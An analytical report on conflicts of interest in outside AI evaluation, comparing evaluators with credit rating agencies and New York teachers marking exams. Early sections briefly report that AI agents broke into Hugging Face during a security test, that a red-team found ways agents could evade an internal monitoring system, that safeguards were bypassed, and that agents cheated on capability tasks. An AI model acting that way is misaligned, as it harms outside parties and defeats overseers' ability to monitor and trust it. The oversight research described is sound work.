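Governments can overrule a company's decision to release a model. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). Since August, the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the EU market.

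One of Anthropic's tests for dangerous automation is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI research. METR, the outside evaluation organisation that investigated OpenAI's agents, estimated in November that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz disagreed and could use METR's estimate to support his case, whereas nobody had a comparable figure for biological risk.

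### What METR depended on after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". In August, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, in which it counted about 700 agents that had joined the attack. METR was able to publish this finding even though companies would rather not see such findings in print.

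METR still depended on OpenAI for its evidence. Its investigators worked from transcripts of OpenAI's agents and used an OpenAI model as one of their tools for reading them. The break-in had a victim outside the company, but another incident on July 19 took place on OpenAI's own research computers. The public knows about that incident only from OpenAI's account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*.

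OpenAI later gave outsiders deeper access to the system that monitors its agents. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, tested it for three weeks. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that agents could avoid monitoring in several ways and that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. The findings led OpenAI to start monitoring those runs for its most capable models within months, but the researchers could test the system only because OpenAI gave them access.

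Evaluators can also depend financially on the companies they evaluate. METR said in 2025 that it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations but used free model access and computing credits from them.

### AEF-1 and its loopholes

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has tried to define independence in its AEF-1 standard. Under this standard, the company that supplies the system must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. The evaluator must publish a conflict of interest policy and disclose conflicts relevant to each evaluation, partly by answering a checklist.

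In late November 2026, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argued in a blog post that the Forum's members had close ties to the AI industry. People involved in the project responded by pointing to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman then reviewed that standard in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) and found gaps in it.

The checklist question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", so someone who left the company last month, or who has an offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman's main example is METR's November assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while the checklist answer was "No".

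The wording of the checklist question supports this criticism. But AEF-1 also has a general rule that evaluators disclose potential conflicts, and Bak-Coleman's evidence for the job talks is a link to the disclosures in METR's own report. METR therefore seems to have disclosed the talks even though the checklist question did not require it. The conflict was still serious. If this was the assessment that put the speed-up at about 1.9, its central estimate was so close to Anthropic's threshold of 2 that even a slight bias could matter. There is no evidence that the job talks affected the estimate.

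The rule against control covers only the company whose system is being tested, so a competitor could own a stake in the evaluator. The evaluator would have to disclose the stake but could still do the evaluation. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its assessors would be Goodfire, an interpretability company in which Anthropic had invested in 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A competitor's investment could make an evaluator too harsh, or too lenient if the evaluator hopes to win the tested company as a client. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let panel members with ties to a competing manufacturer discuss the relevant recommendations but not vote on them.

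Bak-Coleman imagines a man who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, then uses money from their father, who was invited to invest in the company, to evaluate it. No specific checklist question would catch this. The general rule on potential conflicts arguably would, but a checklist is most useful for conflicts people would rather not think about. Bak-Coleman also objects that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

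A company may not invite an evaluator back after it publishes a harsh report. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this, and it's hard to see how any disclosure form could. Every evaluator could declare that it hopes to work with the company again, so the declaration wouldn't distinguish one evaluator from another.

### A third of an evaluator's income

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, says its *Independence and Transparency Policy* is consistent with AEF-1. The policy discloses that in 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These were unrestricted donations, and none came from the companies themselves.

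The donors can't tell Transluce what to conclude, because it refuses money that comes with editorial control. But employees of AI companies usually hold shares in them, so 38% of its income probably came from people who would lose money if a damaging report lowered the value of those shares. The donors may care more about safety than about their shares, which could be why they fund an evaluator. A fair test of the donors' influence would be whether Transluce's findings about Anthropic are milder than other evaluators' findings about the same models.

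The disclosed share of 32% may understate the financial tie, because Transluce counts donors as company employees only if they worked there when they donated. Someone who resigned in March, kept their shares and donated in April would not be counted.

Transluce's policy is stricter than the AEF-1 checklist in some respects. Staff must report potential conflicts when they evaluate a particular system, and anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer is barred from evaluating that developer's systems. Transluce holds no shares in AI developers. It had done no paid evaluations by November 2026, but its policy allows them if it discloses the payment. Like most outside evaluators, it would therefore stand to gain from laws that made companies hire outside evaluators.

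### OpenAI's advice to its evaluators

Much of OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators is sound. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators state exactly what claim a test supports, which tools and budget the model had, and how they checked for cheating, refusals and faulty questions. These choices can change a result greatly. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised a model's budget in a cybersecurity test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but lowered the estimate to about six hours after discounting successes achieved by cheating.

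OpenAI also wants evaluators to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding agent, and advises them on how to get the best performance from its models. In a test for dangerous capabilities, this advice works against OpenAI's commercial interest, because a model that performs better looks more dangerous. But when OpenAI compares its models with a rival's, the same advice would make its own models look better. The guidance partly addresses this problem by recommending a shared set-up for comparisons.

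The guidance does not cover who chooses the evaluator, who pays or what happens if the company dislikes the report. A company could follow every recommendation and still hire only evaluators with a record of mild conclusions. In one test the guidance describes, the UK institute attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards using malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied. The institute found a way around the safeguards that worked for every request, so supplying the test cases does not guarantee a company a good result. A government body also has less to lose than a small non-profit if the company stops cooperating.

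### When disclosing a conflict makes advice worse

AEF-1 and Transluce's policy rely heavily on disclosure, but the best-known experiment on disclosure found that it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) paid volunteers to guess the value of coins in jars they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had studied the jars more closely gave each volunteer a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer's guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

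| Advisers' incentive | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | about $16 | about $14 |
| High guess, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| High guess, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure made the guessers more sceptical, and they guessed about $6 below the advice instead of about $3. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by about $4, which more than cancelled the extra caution. The advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, or they may have felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

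The same researchers found a similar pattern in later experiments, published in 2011 as *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice. This was partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure or when people could decide in private.

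Disclosure worked better when advisers could avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that would bias them. When advisers had to disclose their choice, more of them turned the incentive down, and their advice improved.

Unlike these volunteers, AI evaluators have reputations to protect and expert readers who can check some of their work, so disclosure is less likely to make them exaggerate. The 2014 result suggests that disclosure would help most when an evaluator can avoid the conflict, for example by declining a donation or removing a team member who is in job talks with the company.

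### What the rules require

Current rules vary most in who picks the assessor:

| Rule | Outside assessment | Who selects | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | An outside auditor by December 31, 2026 | The company | The company, as the auditor's client |
| EU AI Act | The Commission may evaluate a model or appoint experts to do it | The Commission | The Commission |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Outside evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions | The company | Not fixed |
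| California's frontier AI law | None, but large developers must disclose how far outsiders took part | The company | Not fixed |

Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to hire auditors and form internal safety teams in an accord signed with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies must choose their auditors a month before then. The internal teams will consist of the companies' own employees, just as aircraft manufacturers' employees approve some designs on behalf of the US regulator.

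The EU's code is stronger than the accord on what outsiders should test, but a company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The Commission has much more power under the AI Act itself, which lets it evaluate general-purpose models and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

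How much the Commission can learn will depend on its access to a model. The Act mentions access through programming interfaces, which let outsiders send questions to a model, and through further technical means such as source code. A draft rule would add the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the computers it runs on and every level of access the company gives its own staff. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, welcomed the draft because some risks don't show up through a programming interface, and because clear rules would avoid long court cases over access.

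In the United States, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would also take the choice of assessor away from companies. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to release an advanced system unless they took part. An experiment in Gujarat, India, assigned private pollution auditors at random and paid them from a common pool, but neither this bill nor any of the rules above would do this for AI auditors.

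## Credit rating agencies paid by the companies they rate

Companies that borrow by selling bonds have chosen and paid the agencies that rate them since the early 1970s, much as AI companies will choose and pay their auditors under the White House accord. A bond is a loan split into pieces that investors can trade. The borrower, or issuer, pays a credit rating agency such as Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's or Fitch to publish an opinion on how likely the issuer is to repay, an arrangement economists call issuer-pays. Economists can compare one agency's ratings with another's and with later defaults, so they have measured this conflict of interest far more precisely than anyone has for AI.

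Ratings run from AAA, the safest, down through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and C to D, which means the issuer has failed to pay. Plus and minus signs divide most of these grades further, and each step is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB- or higher count as "investment grade". A single notch can determine who may buy a bond. In India, for example, mutual funds can't buy bonds rated below BBB-, and insurers' pension businesses can hold only corporate bonds rated AA- or higher.

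### How an issuer shops for a rating

Agencies originally sold their ratings to investors, but later began charging issuers instead. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) mentions a common explanation for the change, which is that photocopiers made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. Charging issuers solved that problem, and it also lets small investors see ratings for free.

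For a complex product, the process works roughly like this:

1. The issuer, or the bank acting for it, shows an agency the planned product and asks for a private "shadow rating".
2. The two sides may argue over the agency's assumptions, and the issuer may change the product to get a better rating.
3. If the issuer likes the result, it pays the agency to publish the rating. If not, it can pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency.

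An agency therefore has a reason to rate generously. But Skreta and Veldkamp show that published ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest, because issuers can collect several ratings and publish only the best, a practice called rating shopping.

In an invented example, an issuer asks two agencies for ratings and publishes the higher one. Each agency is independently right half the time, too high a quarter of the time and too low a quarter of the time, so its ratings are correct on average. The published rating is too high if either agency erred upwards, which has probability 1 − 0.75² = 7/16, and too low only if both erred downwards, which has probability 0.25² = 1/16. On average, the published rating is therefore too high by 7/16 − 1/16 = 0.375 times the size of an error.

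| Size of each error | One agency | Best of two | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notch (simple bond) | 0 | 0.38 notches too high | 0.56 notches too high |
| Three notches (complex product) | 0 | 1.13 notches too high | 1.69 notches too high |

Private testing on Arena raises scores in the same way. The table also shows that companies gain more from shopping for ratings when a product is hard to rate, and that adding a third honest agency makes the published ratings worse.

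In the full model, issuers sometimes publish the lower rating too, because buyers pay more when they are less uncertain. Issuers do this when the two ratings are close, since publishing both then costs them little, and hide the lower one when the ratings are far apart. This could explain why having issuers pay for ratings seemed fairly harmless for 30 years and then failed badly with the complex mortgage products of the 2000s.

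The argument depends on investors taking published ratings at face value. If they knew that issuers hid bad ratings, they would treat a missing rating as bad news, and issuers would have to publish every rating. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* finds that new corporate bonds are more likely to carry a rating from an agency that tends to favour the issuer, and that issuers often delay the less favourable ratings until after the sale. Bonds with inflated ratings default more often, but investors partly allow for the inflation by demanding higher interest on them.

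*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) drops the assumption that agencies are honest. In its model, an agency weighs the fee for a good rating against the business it will lose if the product fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency privately thinks a product deserves a bad rating. A good rating would bring in $500,000, but if the product then failed, the agency would lose $4 million in future business. If the chance of failure is 10%, the expected loss is $400,000, so the agency gains by inflating the rating. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is $800,000, so the agency does better by being honest. The model predicts more inflation in booms, when more investors trust ratings and agencies risk less damage to their reputations.

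### What happened when S&P began charging issuers

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A stronger economy would have raised both agencies' ratings of the same bond, so it can't explain why the difference disappeared.

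S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, as if one bond in five had moved up a whole category. This lowered a bond's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year. Ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. This is good evidence that the payments caused the rise, but not that S&P became less accurate, since its ratings might have been too strict before 1974.

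### Judgement added to the rating model

The products at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis gave agencies more room for judgement. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) pools many loans or bonds and pays investors from the proceeds. It is divided into slices, and the safest slice loses money only after the others have lost theirs. The agency decides how much of the CDO is safe enough for an AAA rating.

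Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. For each one, they compared the AAA share produced by a leading agency's computer model with the share the agency approved. Of the agency's adjustments, 84% increased the AAA share, which favoured the issuer. The average adjustment increased it by 12.1 percentage points.

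The agency's adjustments increased the AAA share most for CDOs with the lowest model results. In the bottom fifth, the model gave 42.6% of the product an AAA rating, while the agency approved 69.4%. In the top fifth, the agency added almost nothing. The managers' experience and protections such as insurance did not explain the adjustments. In the version published in 2012, Griffin and Tang report that CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades.

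The agency also relaxed the standard it applied to the model's results. Until April 2007, more than nine in ten AAA slices met only its standard for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its published standards, the average AAA slice would have been rated BBB, eight notches lower, and would have been worth about 20% less.

Overruling the model made the ratings less accurate in this case, though analysts can have good reasons to do it. The study can't show how much of this was due to the payments, because it has no comparable CDOs whose ratings investors paid for. The banks that designed CDOs also had free access to the agencies' software, so they could adjust a CDO until it passed, much as an AI developer can tune an agent to a published test.

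*The Credit Rating Crisis* counts more than 11,000 downgrades of securities once rated AAA. It also finds that CDO slices rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, which suggests that some issuers had shopped for favorable ratings. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes that S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities.

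### Agencies that sell their clients other services

Rating agencies often sell issuers other services, such as risk management advice. An issuer that buys a lot of advice is worth more to the agency, which gives the agency another reason to keep it happy. Scale AI and Arena are in a similar position because they sell services to companies whose models they rank.

Agencies rarely reveal what each client pays them, but since 2010 Indian regulations have required them to disclose which issuers buy services besides ratings. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) uses these disclosures to study 7,083 companies between 2010 and 2015. Each of its 26,760 observations is one agency's average rating of one company in one year. In 4.4% of them, the company also bought other services from that agency.

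Companies that bought advice had ratings about three notches higher than other companies in the same industries. Most of this gap is not evidence of bias, because strong companies buy more advice. About 31% of AAA observations involved such purchases, compared with fewer than 1% of those below investment grade.

To remove this difference, Baghai and Becker compared different agencies' ratings of the same company in the same year. If a company has ratings from two agencies and buys other services from only one, its financial health can't explain why that agency rates it higher. They also accounted for differences in how strict the agencies were each year. An agency that sold a company other services rated it about 0.3 notches higher than agencies that didn't. The comparison uses only companies with several raters. These account for 562 of the 1,165 observations with such purchases, so the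 effect could differ for companies with only one rater.

The gap grew with the amount paid. The strictest version of the regression gives

extra notches ≈ 0.36 × ln(1 + payment in millions of rupees).

The median payment of 0.52 million rupees (about $7,600) corresponds to a rating 0.15 notches higher. The average payment of 1.65 million rupees corresponds to a rating 0.35 notches higher, and a payment of 10 million rupees to one 0.87 notches higher. Payments from the year before were also linked to higher ratings, so an agency may value the whole relationship rather than just the current year's fee.

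The effect was larger when a better rating mattered more. Baghai and Becker looked at companies rated just below AA- or BBB- by an agency that didn't sell them advice. Agencies that sold these companies advice rated them about 0.85 notches higher. Some of this difference may be due to how Baghai and Becker selected the companies, because when one agency's rating is unusually low, the others tend to be higher anyway.

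The agencies that sold advice might have known their customers better and been right to rate them higher. Baghai and Becker tested this by checking which companies defaulted over the next year. If the higher ratings were deserved, customers and non-customers with the same rating should have defaulted equally often.

| Companies | Average default rate | Difference for customers of other services |
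|---|---|---|
| All | 3.8% | about 1 point higher |
| Investment grade | 1.3% | about 0.7 points higher |
| Below investment grade | 8.3% | about 12 points higher |

Customers defaulted more often. The last row is imprecise because it is based on fewer than 50 observations of customers, and the link between the amount paid and defaults disappeared in the strictest test. But the overall result is still evidence against the more innocent explanations, because customers would have defaulted less often if agencies had discovered hidden strengths or if their advice had made companies safer.

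The data can't distinguish between the two remaining explanations. Agencies may have favoured good customers, or customers may have learned from the advice how to look safer than they were. Similarly, an AI evaluator that coaches a vendor on its tests could publish inflated scores even if it marked every answer honestly.

The Indian agencies had internal barriers against this conflict. They sold other services through separate subsidiaries, and CRISIL, the largest agency, had a written policy to protect its analysts from commercial influence. CRISIL earned only 36% of its revenue from ratings in the 2013 financial year. The barriers may have reduced the bias, but they didn't eliminate it. Disclosure didn't eliminate it either, since all the payments in the study were ones the agencies had to disclose. Baghai and Becker suspect the bias was larger before 2010, when clients' payments were secret,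 but there is no earlier data to check this.

### More agencies, or one that investors pay

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as Fitch grew into a serious competitor, S&P's and Moody's ratings rose, matched market interest rates less closely and became worse at predicting default. This suggests that competition made ratings less accurate, as both theoretical models would predict, although regulators had long hoped it would improve them. Other economists later found that the result was sensitive to how researchers allowed for differences between industries, so it is less secure than the Indian findings.

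Competition matters less if issuers buy ratings from all the main agencies. S&P rates over 94% of US public investment-grade corporate bonds by volume and Moody's rates 98%, according to an opinion article in Open Banker. So at least 92% must have both ratings, which makes it hard for issuers to hide the lower one. Issuers of subprime mortgage securities had more choice. Bolton and colleagues note that after 2005 a growing share of these deals had ratings from only two of the three big agencies, and that any two were enough.

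Coverage by an agency paid by investors seems to have made S&P's ratings more accurate, even though issuers were still paying S&P. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...* (Xia, 2014) examined how S&P's ratings changed after Egan-Jones, a small agency then paid by investors, began to cover a company. S&P's ratings of that company responded more to changes in credit risk. According to a CFA Institute digest of the paper, the market also reacted more strongly to S&P's rating changes.

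S&P probably became more careful because investors could compare its rating with Egan-Jones's rating, which the issuer hadn't paid for. But Egan-Jones probably didn't choose companies at random. If it picked companies that investors were already worried about, S&P might have watched them more closely anyway.

Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found Egan-Jones's own ratings less accurate than S&P's but at least as accurate as Fitch's, and concluded that neither way of paying an agency gives more accurate ratings overall. A rival may therefore improve an established agency's work without being more accurate itself. An outside evaluator could have a similar effect on an AI vendor's grading if clients can compare both scores.

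Investors who pay for ratings can also have a preferred result. An investor who already owns a bond benefits from a high rating, while one who hopes to buy it cheaply may prefer a low one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned towards what the paying investors wanted. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were sophisticated enough to scrutinise the rating. A more basic problem, according to Skreta and Veldkamp, is that investors can learn from a rating somebody else bought. If too few of them pay, the agency can't stay in business.

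### Paying before anyone knows the result

In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, agreed with the three main rating agencies that issuers would pay them upfront, whatever the rating turned out to be. In Bolton and colleagues' model, upfront payment makes agencies honest because the fee no longer depends on a good rating. But issuers can still shop for ratings by paying for two and hiding one, so Bolton and colleagues would also require every rating to be published.

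In an article for CEPR, a network of economists, Skreta and Veldkamp likewise argue that generous agencies and selective issuers can each inflate ratings, so fixing only one of these problems is unlikely to be enough. Upfront payment also gives an agency less reason to investigate thoroughly, because it gets the same fee regardless. These are predictions from a model, not measurements of accuracy after the agreement. An issuer that pays upfront can still choose a more generous agency next time.

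### Making agencies easier to sue

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, the main US financial reform after the crisis, significantly increased rating agencies' legal liability to discourage careless or inflated ratings (Dimitrov, Tang and Palia, 2014). Their paper, *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found no evidence that corporate bond ratings became more accurate. Agencies issued lower ratings and more false warnings, meaning low ratings for companies that then didn't default.

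*Fed Regs Fail* (2015), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, reports the size of these effects for 2006 to 2012. After the Act, agencies rated bonds below investment grade 20% more often and issued nearly twice as many false warnings. When a company was downgraded, its bond and share prices fell only about half as much as they had before the Act, which suggests that investors learned less from each downgrade.

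The likely reason is that investors who lose money on a bond rated AAA may sue, but they have little reason to sue over a bond that was safer than its rating implied. An agency can therefore protect itself by rating everything lower. If a law punished AI companies only for calling a dangerous model safe, they might likewise attach warnings to almost every model until readers stopped noticing them.

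The period studied includes the financial crisis, when investors and agencies had other reasons to change their behaviour. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2022), in *Regulation, asset complexity, and the informativeness of credit ratings*, measured how market prices responded to rating changes and found that the Act's effect depended on the bond's complexity. Greater liability may therefore have improved some ratings and worsened others, but the evidence points to less accurate ratings for the average corporate bond.

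### Rules on advice, data and rotation

Since 2009, US rules have banned an agency from rating a product if the agency or a company in the same group advised on the product's structure. Baghai and Becker doubt that the ban changes much. An agency can still explain why a draft product fell short, and the issuer can revise it and come back. The US regulator allowed this because banning all feedback would have made the rating process harder to understand. Nobody seems to have measured whether the ban made ratings more accurate.

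The same US rule also requires issuers of structured products such as CDOs to give other registered agencies access to the information they gave the agency they hired. An agency that wasn't hired can then publish its own rating and expose an inflated one, as Egan-Jones could with corporate bonds, but it isn't paid for the work. Nobody appears to have measured whether access to the data made ratings more accurate.

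In 2013, the European Union adopted rules requiring issuers of re-securitisations (products built from other structured products) to change rating agencies after four years, with some exceptions. An agency has less reason to please a client it knows it will lose anyway. But hardly anyone was still issuing re-securitisations after the crisis, so there was little evidence of how rotation affected the accuracy of ratings.

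### Private ratings of private credit

The issuer-pays model has since spread to private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and insurers make directly to companies. US life insurers often want these loans rated because the rating affects how much capital regulators require them to hold. The agency may show the rating only to the parties to the deal. In 2025, central bankers and insurance regulators warned that some of these private ratings might be too generous, especially when small agencies were competing for business.

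A private rating is harder to check than a public one. Outsiders can't compare it with another agency's rating of the same loan, as Jiang and colleagues did with bonds, or match it to later defaults. Many of the loans are also too recent to have much of a default record. There is therefore no good public measure of how accurate these ratings are.

Under rules that took effect in January 2026, analysts at US insurance regulators can challenge a rating that differs from their own assessment by three notches or more. The insurer can respond before the regulators decide whether to stop relying on the rating. These challenges could catch serious errors, but the threshold is ten times the average bias that Baghai and Becker found in India, so a small bias across thousands of loans would never trigger one.

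### Where the comparison with AI vendors holds and where it fails

The closest parallel to a rating agency is an outside evaluator that AI companies hire. It has the same reasons to please its clients, who can commission several reports and publish only the best. AI agents often do work that is hard to grade, such as writing a legal memo, and honest evaluators may disagree widely about it. That disagreement gives clients more to gain from shopping for a favorable report, as it does with complex financial products. The evidence from ratings therefore supports a requirement to publish every commissioned report, and it suggests that barriers between an evaluator's departments won't be enough.

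The comparison is weaker for a vendor that grades its own agent, because a rating agency doesn't usually build what it rates. S&P earns a fee for rating a bond, but the issuer gets the borrowed money. Intercom builds the AI agent Fin, counts its resolutions and charges for each one. The temptation to inflate results is probably stronger there than the rating studies suggest. However, a vendor's clients can read the agent's conversations with their customers, while most investors can't inspect a company's books.

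Rating agencies also don't decide what counts as a default. If a borrower misses a payment, every agency's rating of that borrower can be checked against that. Baghai and Becker needed this independent result to show that the higher ratings weren't deserved. With only the agencies' own opinions, they could have shown that the ratings differed but not which were wrong. Resolution rates have no equivalent check unless the client records one, such as how many customers had to call again.

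Defaults can also take a long time to expose a bad rating. In the Indian data, no company rated AAA or AA defaulted within a year, so one year of defaults couldn't show which of those ratings were too generous. A busy support agent can produce thousands of results in a month. A client that recorded what happened to the agent's customers could find an inflated score much sooner than a bond investor could, unless the vendor replaced the agent before the client finished counting the results.

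## Teachers marking their own schools' exams in New York

Teachers in New York marked the state's high school exit exams at the pupils' own schools. Economists could tell from the marks alone that some were inflated, because far more pupils than expected scored exactly the pass mark. Baghai and Becker, by contrast, had to check which Indian companies later defaulted to show that some credit ratings were too high. New York State and New York City then changed the exam marking rules twice in two years, which let economists measure how much each change helped.

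### The exam and its marking rules

Pupils in New York take Regents exams in five core subjects: English, maths, science, US history and global history. Scores run from 0 to 100. Pupils who started high school before autumn 2005 needed at least 55 in all five subjects for the lowest diploma and 65 for the more prestigious Regents Diploma. The state gradually withdrew the lower option, and most pupils who started in or after autumn 2008 needed 65 in every subject to graduate.

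Between 2004 and 2010, marking worked like this:

1. Teachers at the pupil's school marked the paper with the state's answer key and rubric. Two of them marked each essay independently.
2. The school added up the points and used a chart to convert them into a final score. Markers could therefore see how far a pupil was from passing.
3. If a maths or science paper scored between 60 and 64, the school had to mark it again, with different teachers marking the written answers. Principals could order the same for scores between 50 and 54.

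The re-marking rule did not cover papers that had just passed.

State officials already had evidence of generous marking. The New York State Comptroller's *Oversight of Scoring Practices on Regents Examinations* (2009) describes a review in which experts re-marked more than 5,600 papers from two exams taken in June 2005. On one exam, schools had given more points than the experts on 80% of papers and fewer on 5%. On the other, the figures were 58% and 10%. About a tenth of the schools selected for the review never sent their papers.

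The education department replied that agreement between schools and experts was high overall, and on one exam the correlation was 0.92. But the correlation would have been a perfect 1 if schools had scored every paper exactly five points higher than the experts did. Similarly, a high correlation between an AI judge's scores and human scores doesn't show whether the judge's scores are inflated.

### Finding inflation in a histogram

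*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) studied 1.6 million core exams taken by New York City pupils between 2004 and 2010. Neighbouring scores should be about equally common, because pupils don't see the conversion chart and can't aim for exactly 65, the pass mark. Scores away from the pass mark fit this pattern. *Manipulation in the Grading of New York's Regents Examinations* (Dee, Jacob and McCrary, 2011) reports that in US history in June 2009, 3,957 pupils across the state scored 76 and 3,987 scored 77. But only 395 scored 64, while 6,412 scored 65.

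To estimate how many scores teachers had inflated, Dee and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the number of pupils at each score, leaving out scores near the pass marks. They extended the curve through the gap to predict how many pupils would have received each score without inflation. The estimate is then

inflated papers = ½ × (shortage below the pass mark + surplus at or just above it).

For example, suppose 4,000 pupils take a maths exam with these invented results:

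| Score | Predicted pupils | Actual pupils | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 71 | −29 |
| 61 | 102 | 67 | −35 |
| 62 | 104 | 60 | −44 |
| 63 | 106 | 51 | −55 |
| 64 | 108 | 35 | −73 |
| 65 | 110 | 354 | +244 |

There are 236 fewer papers than expected just below the pass mark of 65 and 244 more at or just above it, so teachers inflated about 240 papers. That is 6% of all papers and 46% of the 520 that should have fallen just below 65. About two thirds of the pupils with a 65 did not earn it, although the histogram can't show which ones.

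Dee and colleagues estimated that teachers had inflated 43.9% of the scores near the pass marks, or 5.7% of all core exams. The inflated share of scores near the pass marks ranged from 24% at the 10th-percentile school to 56% at the 90th-percentile school, and no sizeable group of schools had a rate near zero.

The design of the exams doesn't seem to explain the pattern. The state's tests for younger pupils also had important pass marks, but the state marked them centrally and their scores showed no jump. Honest corrections don't explain it either, because they would have raised some papers past 65 and lowered others. In maths and science, where teachers could add single points, almost all the surplus scores were exactly 55 or 65.

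The method can't detect a teacher who adds three points to every paper, because that shifts the whole curve and leaves no gap below the pass mark. The experts' review of the 2005 papers suggests that such general leniency was also common, so a smooth histogram doesn't prove that a grader is fair.

A client could draw the same histogram for an AI judge that gives numerical scores, but should include only the scores of first drafts. If an agent revises its work until it passes, scores will cluster just above the pass mark even with a strict judge. Dee and colleagues avoided a similar problem by using only each pupil's first attempt at an exam.

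### Accountability, pay or sympathy

Schools had an obvious reason to inflate scores, because federal and city officials judged them partly on their Regents results. If this pressure was the main cause, schools under more of it should have inflated more scores. Dee and colleagues found no sign of this:

| Comparison | Near-threshold scores inflated, more pressure | Less pressure |
|---|---|---|
| After or before the accountability systems | 42.4% | 60.0% |
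| Missed or met federal targets the year before | 44.1% | 43.8% |
| City grade of D or F, or of A or B | 43.4% | 42.1% |
| Staff bonuses or no bonuses | 41.3% | 44.2% |

The bonus comparison is the most convincing because it comes from a randomised experiment. Schools offered the bonus could receive up to $3,000 for each unionised staff member if they met a target based partly on Regents pass rates. Teachers at these schools inflated slightly fewer scores than teachers at the other schools.

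Teachers also inflated 37.3% of the scores just below 65 on optional exams in chemistry, physics and advanced maths, so they weren't only trying to help pupils graduate.

The remaining explanation is that teachers wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. Inflating scores seems to have been a habit among particular groups of teachers. Schools that inflated scores on one history exam usually did so on the other, which the same teachers probably marked, but the link between most other subjects was weak. Inflation in a subject also persisted mainly where the same teachers stayed.

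Dee and colleagues reached this explanation by ruling out others, and they had no record of who marked which paper. Some teachers may have wanted to avoid complaints from parents or another year with the same pupil. Among pupils near a pass mark, teachers inflated 46.7% of white and Asian pupils' scores and 43.2% of Black and Hispanic pupils' scores. They also inflated scores less often for pupils with poor behaviour or many absences.

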